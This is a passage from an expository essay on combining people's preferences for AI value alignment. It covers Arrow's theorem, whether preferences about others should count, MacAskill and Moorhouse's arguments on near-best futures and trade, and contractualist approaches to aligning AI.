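Rankings leave out how much people care. Ann would rank the plans in the same order if Y were worth 1 to her instead of 6, but the case for Y as a compromise would be much weaker. If a planner can measure everyone's utilities in the same units, she can add them up. The resulting ranking is transitive, satisfies the Pareto principle, has no dictator, and compares X with Y using only people's utilities for X and Y. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only methods that use rankings alone. But measuring each person's utilities on a separate scale isn't enough, since including plan W changed the order of X and Y under both rescaling methods.

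Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, traces Arrow's result partly to the assumption that people's preferences can't be compared, which he thinks may not apply to AI systems. He is more worried about choices that affect how many people will exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that, even if utilities can be compared, any complete ranking of populations has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept. One example is that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley suggests letting the planner's ranking be incomplete, as a single person's preferences can be. He proves that when comparisons form a cycle, at least two must be left undecided, because transitivity would settle a single undecided one. The planner then has to decide what to do when the ranking doesn't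 settle a choice, such as asking someone or looking for a better option.

### Should preferences about other people count?

In a village of 100, one man practises a minority religion. This raises his utility by 50 and lowers each of his 99 neighbours' utility by 1. Even if these units are comparable between people, adding utilities favours a ban by 99 to 50. Armstrong's procedure for a single person's preferences would produce the utilities to be added, but Armstrong worries that simple addition may give majorities too much power in cases like this.

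One remedy he considers is to ignore all preferences about other people, including nosy ones. The man then keeps his religion by 50 to 0. This also stops popular people from counting for more than lonely ones just because more friends wish them well. But it would also ignore people's wishes for strangers to have basic human rights, along with most of what they want for their culture and institutions. For an abolitionist, ending slavery in another country may matter more than anything in his own life.

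A narrower remedy is to ignore only wishes for other people to suffer. Harsanyi later argued that a utilitarian should leave out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In Armstrong's version, people could still support punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. He thinks most people might agree to this, since they often care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's. He also acknowledges that the line is hard to draw, because wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have lower status. The remedy also wouldn't protect the man in the village if his neighbours believed that a ban would save his soul.

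Either remedy can lead a planner to choose something that everybody likes less than an available alternative, as with Prude and Lewd. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply only to the remaining preferences, so the planner could no longer justify the choice just by pointing to what people want.

Meta-preferences might provide a less arbitrary reason for discounting. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own religious festival at 5 and dislike the other's by 6. Adding their utilities gives each festival a score of 5 − 6 = −1, so both are banned. But Ann wishes she respected other people's choices more, and on reflection would want her dislike to count as only 2. Ben's festival now scores 5 − 2 = 3 and goes ahead, while Ann's still scores −1 and stays banned, so only the less tolerant person keeps their festival.

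Discounting both dislikes to 2 would allow both festivals, but Ben never asked for that. Ann may want to respect Ben's choices only if he respects hers, and a planner who finds that out should not discount her dislike alone. If meta-preferences can reduce the weights, they can also increase them, as when a zealot wishes he cared more about his neighbours' sins. Counting only the tolerant wishes may be right, but that is the planner's own value judgement.

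### How small is the target?

Some people fear that even a world that nearly everyone likes could miss most of what is valuable. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues this about the moral value of whole futures, rather than how good they are for each person. On its scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one as good as the top 0.01 per cent of ways things could go, has a value of 1. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores above 0.9 and a "mostly-great" one above 0.5. The numbers come from gambles, as with the traveller's holidays. A future scores less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

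MacAskill and Moorhouse take as their test case a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people, very little suffering and a restored natural world. They argue that even this world could contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants didn't notice, just as many people in the past didn't see what was wrong with slavery. For example, people might mistreat conscious digital beings or settle for far too small a population.

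They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one low score makes the whole product low. If there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th. These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right might tend to get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

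MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning they count few futures as close to the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that put a ceiling on value can also be fussy if they limit good and bad separately. If one star system's worth of good gets us halfway to the upper limit, one star system's worth of bad can cancel it. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then not be mostly great if even one part in 10²² went badly. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling is less fussy, but it implies that adding one happy star system to a vast, evenly balanced mixture of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into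 a great one.

Many people would refuse to swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. By the essay's definition, these people value the common-sense utopia at more than about 0.6. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but think that the easygoing views have worse problems. Their argument is a reasonable one about which moral view is correct, but a planner who wants to combine the values people actually have should count the refusals as evidence of those values.

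MacAskill and Moorhouse face the same problem as Ann and Ben when they combine moral views instead of people's values. In one example, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on three equally likely views, which averages about 0.53. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. They also compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, and a bold one, with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The bold option is far worse than extinction under one rescaling and much better than the cautious option under another.

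A low score can also mislead. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* objects to calling a future "neutral" just because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. The contributor argues that such a future could still be far better than the world today, and that the joy and freedom in it would be just as real.

### Could trade get us there?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to share the right values and act on them. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to follow them. If there aren't, people who reflect from different starting points have to make too many choices to reach the same conclusions.

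MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. People who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share resources. If some people value only bliss and others mainly value wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of one side that wants to reduce wild animal suffering and another that wants to leave nature alone. If they fight for control with equal chances of winning everything, each has an expected value of 50. If they choose ways of helping animals that disturb nature least, each gets 60 for certain.

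Trade works less well when two groups each want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with environmentalists. Giving each group its own galaxies also wouldn't satisfy someone who minded what happened in the other ones.

Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources, much as Ann threatened Ben. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Majorities might also ban things that only a minority values. And if a few people held all the power, there might be nobody to bargain for the right values.

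MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Considerations like these led him to raise his estimate to about 10 per cent, which he lowered to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

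The calculation leaves out whether anyone can bring about the larger gain. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers this uncertainty the strongest argument against his view. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, instead of choosing that future now.

### Looking for terms people can accept

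Contractualists look for terms that everyone affected could accept. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should work out what people would agree to under fair conditions. One of their definitions of the ideal agreement still maximises a quantity, Nash's product, but leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal.

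Working out the ideal agreement is usually too expensive, so they would let an AI choose between cheaper methods. It might simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule from an earlier agreement. It would pick the method m with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m),

where Δuᵢ is how much person i gains and C(m) is what the method costs. For a routine decision a rule will usually do, while a new and serious conflict may justify bringing the people themselves together.

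Subtracting a penalty for computing time brings back the problem of units. Suppose a simulated negotiation would raise the product of Ann's and Ben's utilities from 10 to 18, with a penalty of 20. The gain of 8 is too small to justify running it. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the product rises from 100 to 180, and the gain of 80 exceeds the same penalty. Someone still has to decide how much benefit to Ann and Ben justifies an hour of computing.

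Levine and colleagues also suggest that people could bargain over how much weight to give one another's welfare, and the AI could then add up their utilities using those weights. This would supply the weights missing from Harsanyi's theorem. Ann and Ben needn't agree on an exact figure, since any multiplier on Ben's utility between 4/3 and 6 leads to Y.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) models contractualism differently, as choosing whatever is best for the person who does worst over time. With Ann and Ben's original numbers, this rule selects Y, where the lower score is 3. But if we add 10 to all of Ben's utilities, which doesn't change his preferences, the lower scores become 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z, so the rule selects X. As Harsanyi explained, adding utilities requires comparing the size of people's gains, while helping the worst off requires comparing how well off they are.

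Other proposals rely on actual contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through contract law, so that people could rely on an agent without trusting its goodwill or working out anybody's utility function. It presents this as a way to apply the contractualism of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In *Against Coercion* (2026), Sekatskaya proposes making AI systems parties to a social contract, which would give them their own reasons to cooperate.

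Contracts suit people who have something to offer and can speak for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't organise or strike, and that people who don't exist yet can't complain. Ann and Ben might agree on a plan that suits them both but harms Ann's grandchildren. A simulated negotiation could include the grandchildren, but its designers would have to decide what the grandchildren would want, which will partly depend on the town they grow up in.
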